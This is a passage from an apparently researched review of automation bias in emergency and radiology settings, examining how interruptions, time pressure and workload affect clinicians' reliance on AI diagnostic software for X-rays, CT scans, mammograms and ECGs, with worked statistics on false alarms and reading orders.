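A more basic problem is that these interruptions came after the student had decided to check. If a heavy load increases reliance, it probably does so by making people check fewer things, or not check at all. The experiment tested whether an interruption spoils a check already under way, and with incorrect alerts it apparently didn't. Students had plenty of time to resume, and the half-finished prescriptions still on the screen showed them where they had stopped, whereas an X-ray does not show which parts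 the reader has already searched. Lyell and colleagues also think that more demanding competing tasks might have had a different effect.

The exclusions give some evidence of how the students relied on the alerts. In the interrupted scenario with incorrect alerts, 116 of the 120 students opened the drug reference, but 92 of those 116 missed the dangerous drug. The alert linked to the reference entry for the drug it warned about, so many of them may have checked that drug and not the others. A clinician would make the same mistake by studying the area the software boxed on a wrist X-ray and only glancing at the other bones.

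Checking the right drug did not always help either. Of the same 116 students, 69 left out the safe drug, even though the reference could have shown them that the warning was wrong. Some of them may have looked up only other drugs, but Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people accepted bad advice after consulting all the information they needed to reject it. An interruption can hardly explain those errors, and more time might not prevent them.

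Complexity made little difference either. With incorrect alerts, students missed slightly fewer errors in the complex scenarios than in the simple ones (p = 0.46). But with no alerts they missed about the same share in both, so the complex scenarios may not have been much harder. Earlier research on difficulty is mixed. Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the monitoring was more demanding. They also cite a study of general practitioners by Goddard and colleagues, in which difficult cases made doctors less accurate when they worked without software, but no more likely to accept wrong advice from it.

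### Lower load among those who missed errors

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published a second analysis of the same experiment, focused on cognitive load. Students who missed errors had a lower cognitive load than those who caught them, although the researchers had expected high load to increase automation bias.

This result counts against the idea that students failed to check the alerts because they were overloaded. But relying on the alerts could itself have lowered their load, because comparing a patient's history with the reference entries for several drugs is hard work, and students who left it to the software had less to think about. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to impose the load themselves, for example by giving students a second task whether or not they chose to check.

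Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later analysed how students used the drug reference. Students spent less time checking it, by the study's measure, when the system gave alerts than when it did not. When the alerts were incorrect, students who checked less made more errors. Some of this link may reflect differences between students, since a careful student might both check more and know more about drugs.

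This seems to conflict with the exclusions from the interrupted scenarios, which imply that 84 students opened the reference without alerts, 98 with correct alerts and 116 with incorrect ones. Both results could be true if an alert prompts a quick look at one drug but discourages a thorough look at the rest. Counting how often clinicians open an image or click on a result would then be a poor measure of scrutiny, because it would include the quick looks but miss the decline in thorough ones.

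### Pathologists against the clock

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied time pressure with experienced readers and real images. Twenty-eight pathology experts, 15 of whom had worked in the field for more than 15 years, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with software that displayed its own estimate. In both rounds, half the images each had a ten-second countdown.

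A percentage lets researchers measure how far advice moves someone. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, and the software estimates 50%. If the pathologist's final estimate is 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the pathologist stays at 30% and 1 if they adopt the software's 50%. If the final estimate is 25%, the weight is −0.25, because the pathologist has moved away from the software's estimate. The weight is undefined when the software's estimate equals the pathologist's initial one.

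Rosbach and colleagues used a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1:

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without software | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with software | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the software | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error when this happened | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

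The software made the experts more accurate on average, and they relied on it more when they had only ten seconds (p = 0.017). In a separate statistical model of their final estimates, the influence of the software's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the influence of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

These experts relied on the software more than the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, where the radiologists' estimates moved only 18.3% closer to the software's. The task may explain the difference, since people find it hard to judge proportions of cells by eye, and a pathologist may reasonably believe that a computer counts better.

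### Was the extra reliance a mistake?

Relying more on software under time pressure could be sensible, because the reader's own judgement gets worse. If two estimates have independent errors, the weight on the software's estimate that gives the most accurate combination is

w = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_s²)

where σ_r is the typical size of the reader's errors and σ_s is that of the software's. As the reader's errors grow, w rises.

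Without software, the experts' average error was 13.6 points with no time limit and 15.3 points with one. If a weight of 0.48 on the software was right without the limit, and the software was equally accurate in both conditions, the formula gives a weight of 0.54 with the limit, exactly the weight the experts used. The match is partly luck, since people and software tend to err on some of the same images, and 0.48 may not have been the right weight. But it shows that an increase in reliance of this size need not reflect bias.

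The increase might also be smaller than it looks. Rosbach and colleagues' version of the measure counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, even a move away from the software's advice. A pathologist who goes from 30% to 25% when the software's estimate is 50% scores 0.17, although the ordinary weight of advice is negative. Estimates made in ten seconds are probably more erratic than unhurried ones, which would raise the score under time pressure even if people trusted the software no more than before. The statistical model has a related weakness, since a hurried first estimate predicts less reliably what the expert would think on a second look.

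The researchers counted overturned judgements by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one type of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the software (about 7%), an expert who had been right without it switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the software. In another 29, the software led an expert to correct an initial mistake. At this threshold the software did slightly more harm than good, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

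The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the software was right. Experts could make this kind of mistake only when they had been right without the software and the software was wrong, so the share among those cases must have been higher. But some of the 38 switches might have happened without any advice, since an expert who first estimates 27% might say 23% two weeks later. A control group that made both sets of estimates without software would have shown how common this is.

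Time pressure did not change how often the software overturned a correct judgement, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the true difference could be as large as about four percentage points in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points. They did not test this difference for significance. An ordinary t-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.19, which is weak evidence of an increase.

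The researchers grouped the experts into four bands by experience, from under five years in the field to over 15, and reliance on the software fell by about 0.06 from each band to the next. That would make the least experienced group about 0.18 more reliant than the most experienced, a difference three times the effect of the time limit. If the same is true of fractures, a reader's experience may affect reliance more than time pressure does. But only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the software slightly less.

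Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown also differs from the pressure of a full waiting room. Their experts had less time for each image but no other tasks, whereas an emergency clinician may be thinking about 12 other patients while reading an X-ray.

### When hurry reduces reliance

Other studies differ on whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance on automation. According to Rosbach and colleagues' review of earlier work, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended less. The review also describes a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with the help of AI and were less able to move away from its prediction when they had less time. In research on consumers' judgements of prices, however, time pressure did not significantly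 affect how strongly an initial figure influenced people.

One reason for the disagreement could be the effort it takes to use the advice. If the software's answer is already on the screen, accepting it is quicker than working one out, so people in a hurry will tend to accept it. If they have to wait for the answer, open another page or work out what it means, they can save time by ignoring it. Rosbach and colleagues' software displayed its estimate next to the image, which made it easy to use.

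In the Danish emergency departments that Jul and colleagues studied, the software's results were slow to arrive, so a busy shift would probably reduce reliance on them, along with any benefit. In departments where the software's boxes appear as soon as the X-ray opens, a busy shift seems more likely to increase reliance. Faster software would therefore help hurried clinicians find more fractures, but it could also make them more likely to miss the ones it doesn't mark.

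A clinician might ignore the software when its result is late and, in the same shift, accept a timely "no finding" without much of a search. An average over the whole shift could then show no change in reliance, even though the clinician used the software badly in both situations.

### What an emergency experiment would need

A brief search of PubMed found no experiment that varied interruptions or patient volume while emergency clinicians read images with software. Even studies designed to measure automation bias in radiology tend to leave workload out. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, or bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans. The software raised at least one false alarm in half of the cases. The radiologists read every case with and without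 the software, so the study can measure the software's influence but not whether that influence grows when radiologists are busier.

An experiment on emergency work would need four conditions, in which clinicians read X-rays with or without software and with or without interruptions. The interruptions should come at times chosen in advance, whether or not the clinician has looked at the software's result. This would avoid the problem in the prescribing experiment, where only people who checked were interrupted. Some interruptions should come before the clinician opens the image, since a clinician who is already dealing with another problem may never start a proper search.

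The number of readings a study needs depends on how much interruptions add to the harm. Suppose that, of the fractures the software overlooks, undisturbed clinicians find 67% without the software and 40% with it, while interrupted clinicians find 60% without it and 25% with it. The software then lowers detection of these fractures by 27 percentage points for undisturbed clinicians and 35 for interrupted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that eight-point difference, researchers would need about 4,350 readings of overlooked fractures, or about 109 from each of 40 clinicians. If the difference were 20 points, fewer than 700 readings would be enough. These figures are for independent readings, and the real number would depend on how much clinicians differ from one another.

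## Does the software lighten the load or add to it?

There is little evidence that automated second readers reduce clinicians' workload overall. They can save time on normal images, but clinicians spend some of that time checking false alarms, explaining disagreements and responding to alerts. The clearest savings come from breast screening, where software can replace a second human reader. In emergency imaging, it usually adds another result for the same clinician to consider.

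### Time saved and time spent

Reviews disagree on whether AI saves time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27%. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe a review of 48 studies of efficiency in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the results on time showed a saving, but the reviewers found no significant saving when they pooled comparable studies. With only 12 studies to pool, they might have missed a modest effect. On the other hand, more than half of the 48 studies had a declared or possible conflict of interest.

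The most obvious saving is a shorter search after a result of "no finding", though a shorter search is riskier if the software has overlooked something. A positive result usually takes time, because the clinician has to look at the marked area and decide whether to believe it, and may want another X-ray view or a senior colleague's opinion. Parikh and Lexa add that some hospitals keep the software's findings permanently in the picture archive. Some radiologists now write in their reports why they disagree with a false alarm, with good reason, since people seem to blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if software had detected it. Small delays also add up. In the Danish departments that Jul and colleagues studied, clinicians had to close and reopen the X-ray file before the result appeared.

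Reordering the worklist does not reduce the work. Suppose five scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to read, and the software moves the last one to the front. That patient's result arrives 40 minutes sooner and the other four each arrive ten minutes later, so the total wait is the same. The change is worthwhile if the first patient has a dangerous blood clot, but a false alarm delays four people with no medical benefit. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of an emergency department that installed software for detecting clots in the lungs. Nine months later, neither reporting nor patient turnaround had become faster.

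### False alarms in one shift

The expected number of false alarms in a shift is

false alarms = N × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

where N is the number of images and prevalence is the share that are abnormal. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied a large American hospital system that performed 1,200 to 1,600 CT scans a month for suspected lung clots in late 2020 to 2022. About a third took place at night, or roughly 16 a night across eight sites. The table compares those nights with a shift of 100 limb X-rays and with an invented program for a rare finding:

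| Software | Images | Abnormal | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clots, average published accuracy | 16 | 10% | 88% | 86% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Lung clots, judged by this system's radiologists | 16 | 10% | 85% | 98% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Fractures, accuracy from Kettering | 100 | 27% | 90% | 96% | 24 | 3 |
| Fractures, accuracy from Leipzig | 100 | 27% | 92% | 83% | 25 | 12 |
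| Rare finding (invented) | 100 | 1% | 90% | 95% | 0.9 | 5.0 |

The second row assumes that the radiologists were right whenever they disagreed with the software, so it overstates the software's accuracy if they sometimes accepted its errors. Even so, one program can raise seven times as many false alarms as another for the same condition. When the finding is rare, most alarms are false even if the software is fairly specific. A department that runs five independent programs on the same scan, each with a specificity of 95%, would get at least one false alarm on 23% of its normal scans.

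Whether the software saves time depends on how long each alarm takes to dismiss. Suppose a correct "no finding" saves ten seconds and a false alarm adds a minute. With the accuracy from Kettering, the clinician would save about 12 minutes on the normal X-rays in a shift and lose three to false alarms, while with the accuracy from Leipzig, the clinician would save ten and lose 12. With these invented times, the software breaks even on normal images at a specificity of about 86%. If settling a false alarm took a phone call to a senior colleague, the software would need to be much more specific to break even.

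### A field study of lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 CT scans from 2012 to 2024 for suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists. The hospitals introduced the software in stages between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the list and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey mark.

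| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 54,150 | 62,915 |
| Radiologists signing reports | 309 | 187 |
| Scans per radiologist per month, average | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Scans per radiologist per month, median | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Time from order to diagnosis | 3.57 hours | 3.72 hours |
| The same, when the radiologist found a clot | 3.23 hours | 3.61 hours |
| Scans with a clot, according to the radiologist | 10.11% | 10.25% |
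| Patients who died within 30 days | 4.3% | 5.1% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the software improved the radiologists' workflow, because each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans while the time per scan stayed at about 3.6 hours. But neither figure measures the software's effect on workflow.

The 3.6 hours run from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, so they include the wait for the scanner, the scan itself and the wait for a radiologist. Reading takes much less time; the typical radiologist signed a report about 15 minutes after starting the draft. The average time from order to diagnosis rose by nine minutes after the software arrived, with a margin of error of about eight minutes either way. If the software had cut a third off a 15-minute reading, longer waits elsewhere could easily have hidden the five-minute saving. The time rose by 23 minutes for patients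 with a clot, whose scans the software is supposed to speed up. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think that radiologists may have reviewed these scans for longer, but a longer queue for the scanner would also increase the time from order to diagnosis.

Ten scans a month are also a small part of a radiologist's job. At 15 minutes each, the increase from 5.3 to 10.4 scans adds about an hour and a quarter of work a month. The study counted only scans for lung clots, so the radiologists may have been reading more or fewer images of other kinds.

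Growth in demand probably explains most of that increase. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report a 16% rise in scans, but they compare more than seven years before the software with at most five years after it. Monthly scans rose by roughly 70%, from about 600 to over 1,000. If the same number of radiologists had shared the scans each month, this alone would have raised the average from 5.3 to about 9. The hospitals may also have given these scans to fewer radiologists. After the software arrived, the busiest quarter of the radiologists read 77% of the scans.

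The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, but the rise in deaths within 30 days is too large to attribute to chance. COVID-19 is a more likely cause than the software, since the pandemic occurred during the second period. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%, so the patients may have been more acutely ill. Because of these changes, a simple comparison of the two periods cannot isolate the software's effects. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate them using the software's staggered introduction.

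### Agreement with the software

On average, the radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But radiologists found a clot in only about 10% of scans, so they would have agreed with about 90% of the negatives and 10% of the positives even if the software had produced its results at random. They also disagreed with similar numbers of each, about 940 positives and 850 negatives among the 53,880 scans with results from both the software and a radiologist.

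Agreement between a radiologist and the software doesn't show that the software influenced the radiologist. A radiologist who ignores an accurate program and reads the scan well will agree with it most of the time.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from later events that the alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly, which would be automation bias. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues accept that their data fit both explanations, and add that fear of being blamed for a missed clot could have had the same effect.

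Under both explanations, radiologists accepted alarms they would once have rejected. The software flagged about 10.7% of scans, so accepting another 18% of those alarms should have raised the share of scans with a diagnosed clot by about two percentage points, but that share hardly changed. Perhaps the software began to raise fewer doubtful alarms, or the mix of patients changed. Publishing the software's positive rate for each year would help settle this, and an independent panel could re-read a sample of accepted and rejected alarms.

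Repeat scans provide only a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the software was right. The published percentages imply that 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the software's positive result. On the second scan, the radiologist and the software both found a clot in eight of these patients and no clot in 17. Some of the eight clots may have formed after the first scan. Of 48 patients rescanned after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, 26 had a second scan that both read as clear. The first diagnosis could still have been right, since those patients may have had treatment in the meantime.

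Radiologists showed no clear sign of deferring to the software more at night. They rejected 18.5% of positive results by day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% overnight, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Time of day is only a rough measure of workload, so busy nights could still differ from quiet ones. Rejection rates varied much more between radiologists. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the positive results while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists who opened the image attached to the alert least often and those who opened it most often both agreed with about 81% of positive results, compared with 91% for a group in between. Those who opened it least may have been ignoring the alerts, and those who opened it most may have been checking them closely, so the same rejection rate could reflect very different amounts of scrutiny.

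### Alerts as interruptions

Like a telephone call, an alert can interrupt a radiologist who is reading another patient's scan or is halfway through the scan it concerns. In the lung clot study, the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases when the alert came, so moving those scans up the list could not have made the radiologist open them sooner. When the alert came before the radiologist opened the scan, it was typically about nine minutes earlier.

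These timings may not describe lung clots alone. The 148 radiologists in this part of the study received an average of 702 notifications each, or about 104,000 in total, but the software flagged only about 5,700 scans for a suspected clot. If all the notifications reached the radiologists' screens, there were about 18 for each flagged scan. The notifications may include repeats, negative results or other conditions. Radiologists looked at the accompanying picture for about a third of their notifications.

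Software can also reduce interruptions if its negative results are reliable enough that nobody has to stop work to check them. Emergency physicians have argued for years about whether to use it this way for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. In the United States, a doctor is supposed to see the ECG of every patient with chest pain within ten minutes of arrival, so a nurse or technician hands each new tracing to a physician who is usually busy with someone else. The machine has already printed its own interpretation by then, and physicians disagree about whether a tracing it labels "normal" can wait.

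### Can a "normal" tracing wait?

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, proposed that software can lighten the load. They collected 855 tracings at a North Carolina hospital, and the computer labelled 222 of them normal. A cardiologist disagreed with 13 of these, which two emergency physicians then reviewed. One of the physicians would have given one patient a bed immediately. According to REBEL EM's *Triage ECGs*, that patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day.

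Two larger studies used the same software, Marquette 12SL from GE. *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG in Emergency Department Triage* (Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues, 2023) found no heart attacks among 2,275 patients whose tracings the computer had called normal or otherwise normal. *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,051 patients whose computer readings were normal. Three needed a relevant change in emergency care, including two sent urgently for a procedure to examine the heart's arteries.

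The critics, led by emergency physician Stephen Smith, want doctors to see every tracing immediately. *Just a few cases that the computer called "normal"*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, objects that the lower confidence limit in Hughes and colleagues' study was only 97%, and asks whether readers would accept being 97% sure that they were not missing an emergency. Smith and his colleagues also argue that researchers should judge a tracing by what happened to the patient, not by a cardiologist's opinion of it. Some patients have a completely blocked heart artery without ST elevation, the pattern doctors traditionally look for, and a cardiologist may call their tracings normal too.

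Relias Media's *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* describes Jesse McLaren's study of 394 patients who had emergency treatment for a blocked coronary artery over seven years. The computer had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of them (4.1%). Emergency physicians spotted the blockage straight away in more than a third of these 16, and those patients had their arteries reopened sooner.

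The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different rates. Hughes and colleagues measured how often patients with a normal result had an emergency, while McLaren measured how often the computer labelled an emergency normal. Suppose a department records 10,000 tracings, 100 of them from patients with a blocked artery. If the computer labels 4,000 tracings normal, including four of those 100, it misses 4% of the blocked arteries, but about 99.9% of its normal results are correct.

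In Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues' study, there were about 350 normal tracings for each relevant change in care, which suggests about 350 interruptions to help one patient. If more than one in 350 interruptions harmed another patient as much as the change in care helped, the department would do better to let normal tracings wait. None of these studies measured the harm from interruptions, and the experiments on interrupted readers are too small to estimate it.

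The software would also prevent only a modest number of interruptions. Hughes and colleagues' 222 normal tracings came to about two a day. In Deutsch and colleagues' hospital, about 60% of tracings would still need an immediate look.

Waiting is riskier in some departments than others. Deutsch and colleagues propose that the physician read a normal tracing when they see the patient, which might be 20 minutes later on a quiet morning and several hours later on a bad night. The rule spares the physician most on busy shifts, when a missed heart attack would also go unnoticed for longest. They did not follow patients after they left hospital, so they could not count anyone who went home with a blocked artery and came back later.

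Interrupting a physician helps only if that physician can recognise the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025), including Smith, acknowledge that most emergency clinicians cannot accurately diagnose many of the subtle tracings these heart attacks produce. They tested a newer program on 42 patients who had a blocked artery and at least one tracing that older software had called normal. The newer program flagged the first tracing in 34 of them (81%).

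That comparison favours the new program because the researchers chose cases where the older software had failed but Smith had recognised the blockage. It also included no healthy patients, so it could not measure false alarms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the program.

Elsewhere, the new program detected 66% of blocked arteries with a specificity of 97.7%. Karim and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of first tracings come from patients with a subtle blockage. At those rates, the program might find ten of the 15 blockages in 1,000 tracings and raise 23 false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (2025) cites a multicentre evaluation in which false positives ranged from 5% to 15%, which would mean about 50 to 150 false alarms. Either way, the physician would stop for far fewer than 1,000 tracings. Whether patients would be safer depends on how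 many of the five missed blockages a hurried physician would have spotted unaided, which nobody seems to have measured in the same patients.

### Burnout

Many hospitals hope that software will make radiologists' work less exhausting. Parikh and Lexa cite a survey of heads of American academic radiology departments in which 80% were optimistic about AI. Reducing burnout was one of the department heads' two main reasons for planning to use it.

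The evidence comes mostly from two Chinese surveys with opposite results. Liu and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists and found burnout in 40.9% of those who used AI and 38.6% of those who did not. Heavier use was associated with more burnout, and the risk was higher still among users who had a heavy workload or disliked the software. Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals and found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer.

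The first difference is small. Liu and colleagues report p < 0.001, but a simple comparison of groups this size gives a p-value of about 0.055, so the result seems to depend on how they weighted the answers. Both surveys questioned people only once. Overstretched hospitals may be quicker to buy software, which would make users look more burnt out. Exhausted radiologists may leave or stop using it, which would make long-term users look healthier. Either or both could happen without the software changing how anyone felt. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after their department introduced it. Emergency clinicians would need a separate study, because reading images is only part of their job.

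### Harder cases or more cases?

If software does free time, a hospital can use it to look more closely at difficult images or to read more images. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) write that triage software shortens the time to diagnosis, but that nobody has documented radiologists shifting their attention to complex work. They also repeat an objection from readers of their forecasts, that digital archives and voice recognition led to more scans instead of spare time. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment and AI, so he has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

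Software can reduce workload in breast screening. Beger and colleagues cite two trials in which human reading fell by 44% and 46% with no loss of diagnostic performance. Both compared the software with a routine in which two people read every mammogram, so one whole human reading could be removed. The first reading of an emergency X-ray cannot be removed in the same way, because someone still has to treat the patient that evening.

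Using the spare time for harder cases might not feel like a lighter load either. Parikh and Lexa point out that reading normal images refreshes radiologists' sense of normal anatomy, and that reading only complicated scans all day could be stressful. Many American radiologists also earn more when they read more, with little adjustment for difficulty, so they have a financial reason to fill any spare time with quick cases.

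An emergency clinician who saves ten seconds on each of 30 X-rays gains five minutes, but will probably spend them on the next patient and be as busy as before. Seeing that patient sooner would be a benefit. In Deffaa and colleagues' trial in Leipzig, however, children spent no less time in the department when the software was on, so there was no sign of even that benefit.

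## Which working arrangements protect scrutiny on a busy shift?

Reading the image before seeing the software's result probably protects the first search best, and having the software check finished reports disturbs the reader least. None of the studies here compares these arrangements in a busy emergency department. The strongest evidence is for immediate reporting by a radiographer, which needs no software. In Hardy and colleagues' randomised trial, clinicians missed one injury with immediate reports, compared with 12 without them.

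### Three reading orders

Suppose the man with the sore wrist has a faint fracture. The three reading orders differ in what the clinician knows while searching for it, and in what happens afterwards:

| | Concurrent reading | Sequential reading | Post-report check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | Image and software's result | Image only | Image only |
| Software's result appears | Immediately | After a first decision | After the report, if the two disagree |
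| Extra time | Checking the boxes | A second look at every image | Reopening the disputed images |
| Main risk | A shorter search after "no finding" | Dropping a correct diagnosis | A query that comes too late or interrupts another case |

In all three arrangements, the software can help when it detects a fracture that the clinician misses. If the software overlooks a fracture, the patient depends on the clinician's own search, and concurrent reading is the arrangement most likely to shorten that search.

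Concurrent reading is usually the quickest arrangement. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies, mostly of software that looks for nodules on chest CT, in which it took less time than sequential reading and was only slightly less accurate. But a small drop in average accuracy can hide a larger drop on the few nodules that the software overlooked.

Sequential reading requires a second look at each X-ray. At five seconds per look, this adds about eight minutes over 100 X-rays. The Danish departments that Jul and colleagues studied often read sequentially by accident, because the automated result took eight minutes to arrive.

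A post-report check can run only after someone has written a report. The resident who reads the night-time CT writes one anyway, but the clinician treating the wrist may write only a line in the notes. The department would have to ask that clinician to record "fracture" or "no fracture" before the patient leaves. If the software checks only the radiologist's report the next day, the patient will already have gone home.

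### Can advice still mislead someone who reads first?

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) shifted some of the software's mammogram recommendations by one category and showed them to radiologists either before or after they made their own judgement. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists who saw the altered recommendation first followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they gave their own judgement first, they changed a correct answer to match the software in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

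The difference is about two percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. The two figures also count different things. A radiologist who saw the advice first and agreed with it might have chosen that category anyway, whereas one who switched after seeing the advice had clearly changed their mind. The advice may therefore have had at least as much influence when it came second.

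This weakens the case for sequential reading but does not settle whether it helps prevent missed fractures. The radiologists were choosing between neighbouring categories, which mostly takes judgement, whereas sequential reading is meant to protect the search. A clinician who has not yet seen "no finding" cannot use it as a reason to stop looking. But a clinician who has found a faint line may still dismiss it if the software disagrees. The residents in Ziegner and colleagues' Leipzig study read first and still abandoned some right diagnoses after seeing the software's result, though they corrected more wrong ones.

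AuntMinnieEurope's article suggests that a safer routine may need an unaided first reading and a written record of it. The record would also give an emergency clinician something to return to after an interruption, just as radiologists in Drew and colleagues' study looked back at their half-finished reports after a telephone call.

A program could make clinicians read the image first by hiding its boxes until they enter an answer. But a clinician in a hurry could click "no fracture" to reveal the boxes and then read the image with them visible, as in concurrent reading. The hospital could detect this by recording how long the image was open before each answer.

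### Checking finished reports

Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, checked 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals after radiologists had reported on them. One program analysed the image and another extracted the findings from the report. The system flagged a case if the first program detected something that the second did not find in the report. Only seven types of finding could trigger a flag, including nodules, pneumothorax and rib fractures.

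The system flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the software company, Oxipit, reviewed them all and judged that 47 showed an important missed finding. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of these and rejected the other 12 because the finding was doubtful, already known or unimportant.

The system raised about 151 flags for each confirmed miss. The company's radiologist reviewed the whole set in less than five hours, at about three seconds a case, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. That is not much time, but the radiologist was working through a batch with no patients waiting. If an on-call resident took a minute to reopen each flagged case, finding one confirmed miss would take about two and a half hours.

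A narrower check would take less work. The system flagged 169 possible pneumothoraces, of which six, or one in 28, were confirmed misses. The rate was about one in 155 for nodules and one in 440 for consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). A pneumothorax may need treatment the same night, while a nodule can usually wait for a daytime reviewer. An emergency department could therefore send pneumothorax flags to the resident at once and leave the rest until morning.

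Topff and colleagues conclude that radiologists missed very few important findings. Their study cannot establish this, because it counted only misses that the software flagged and the reviewer then accepted. Fewer than one in 100 flags was a real miss, and people tend to overlook rare targets. The reviewer also spent three seconds on each case and did not have the patient's earlier X-rays. Topff and colleagues cite two studies in which reviewers found relevant misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of chest X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. Differences in the patients and in what counted as relevant could explain much of the gap between those rates and their own, but a second look at a random sample of the dismissed flags would have helped show whether the reviewer had overlooked any misses. The study also left out bedside X-rays, which hospitals often use for the sickest patients.

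Newer studies had far fewer false flags. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (2025) describes a similar check for lung clots on 1,534 heart scans. The image program's results differed from the reports on 17 scans. In ten of these, the radiologist had missed a clot. Five were false alarms, and in the other two the radiologist had mentioned the clot but the report-reading program failed to detect the mention.

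Gurabi and colleagues compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports in Budapest before the radiologists could use the software. They did not run a post-report check, but one would have flagged the 182 of 1,174 cases in a month where the software and the report disagreed, about six a day. The published counts imply that the report was wrong in about 81 of the 182.

| | Cases | Disagreements | Errors in the report | Disagreements per error |
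|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Topff and colleagues) | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Heart scans, lung clots only | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Trauma X-rays (Gurabi and colleagues) | 1,174 | 182 | about 81 | 2.2 |

These ratios cannot be used to rank the programs. Topff and colleagues counted only misses that could affect a patient's care, while the Budapest figure includes trivial fractures and fractures the radiologist had wrongly diagnosed. The radiologists reading heart scans missed 10 of the 22 confirmed clots, perhaps because they were concentrating on the heart, so there was more for the check to find.

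An immediate automated check of emergency head scans could add to the usual morning review. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), two radiologists and three programs read 3,902 examinations for bleeding in the brain. Together, the programs detected 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. The second radiologist caught 16 of these and missed the other eight. An immediate check could have brought the 16 corrections forward and added the eight. The programs raised false alarms on at most 209 scans, or about nine for each of the 24 bleeds. These figures pool three programs, so a hospital that bought only one might catch fewer bleeds.

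### Expecting a later check

A reader who knows that software will check the report may search less carefully. The stopping rule for a wrist X-ray shows why this could be tempting. In the earlier example, 12 patients are waiting and finding a fracture is worth ten hours of waiting. Under the rule, the clinician should stop after 34 seconds and will miss 3% of fractures.

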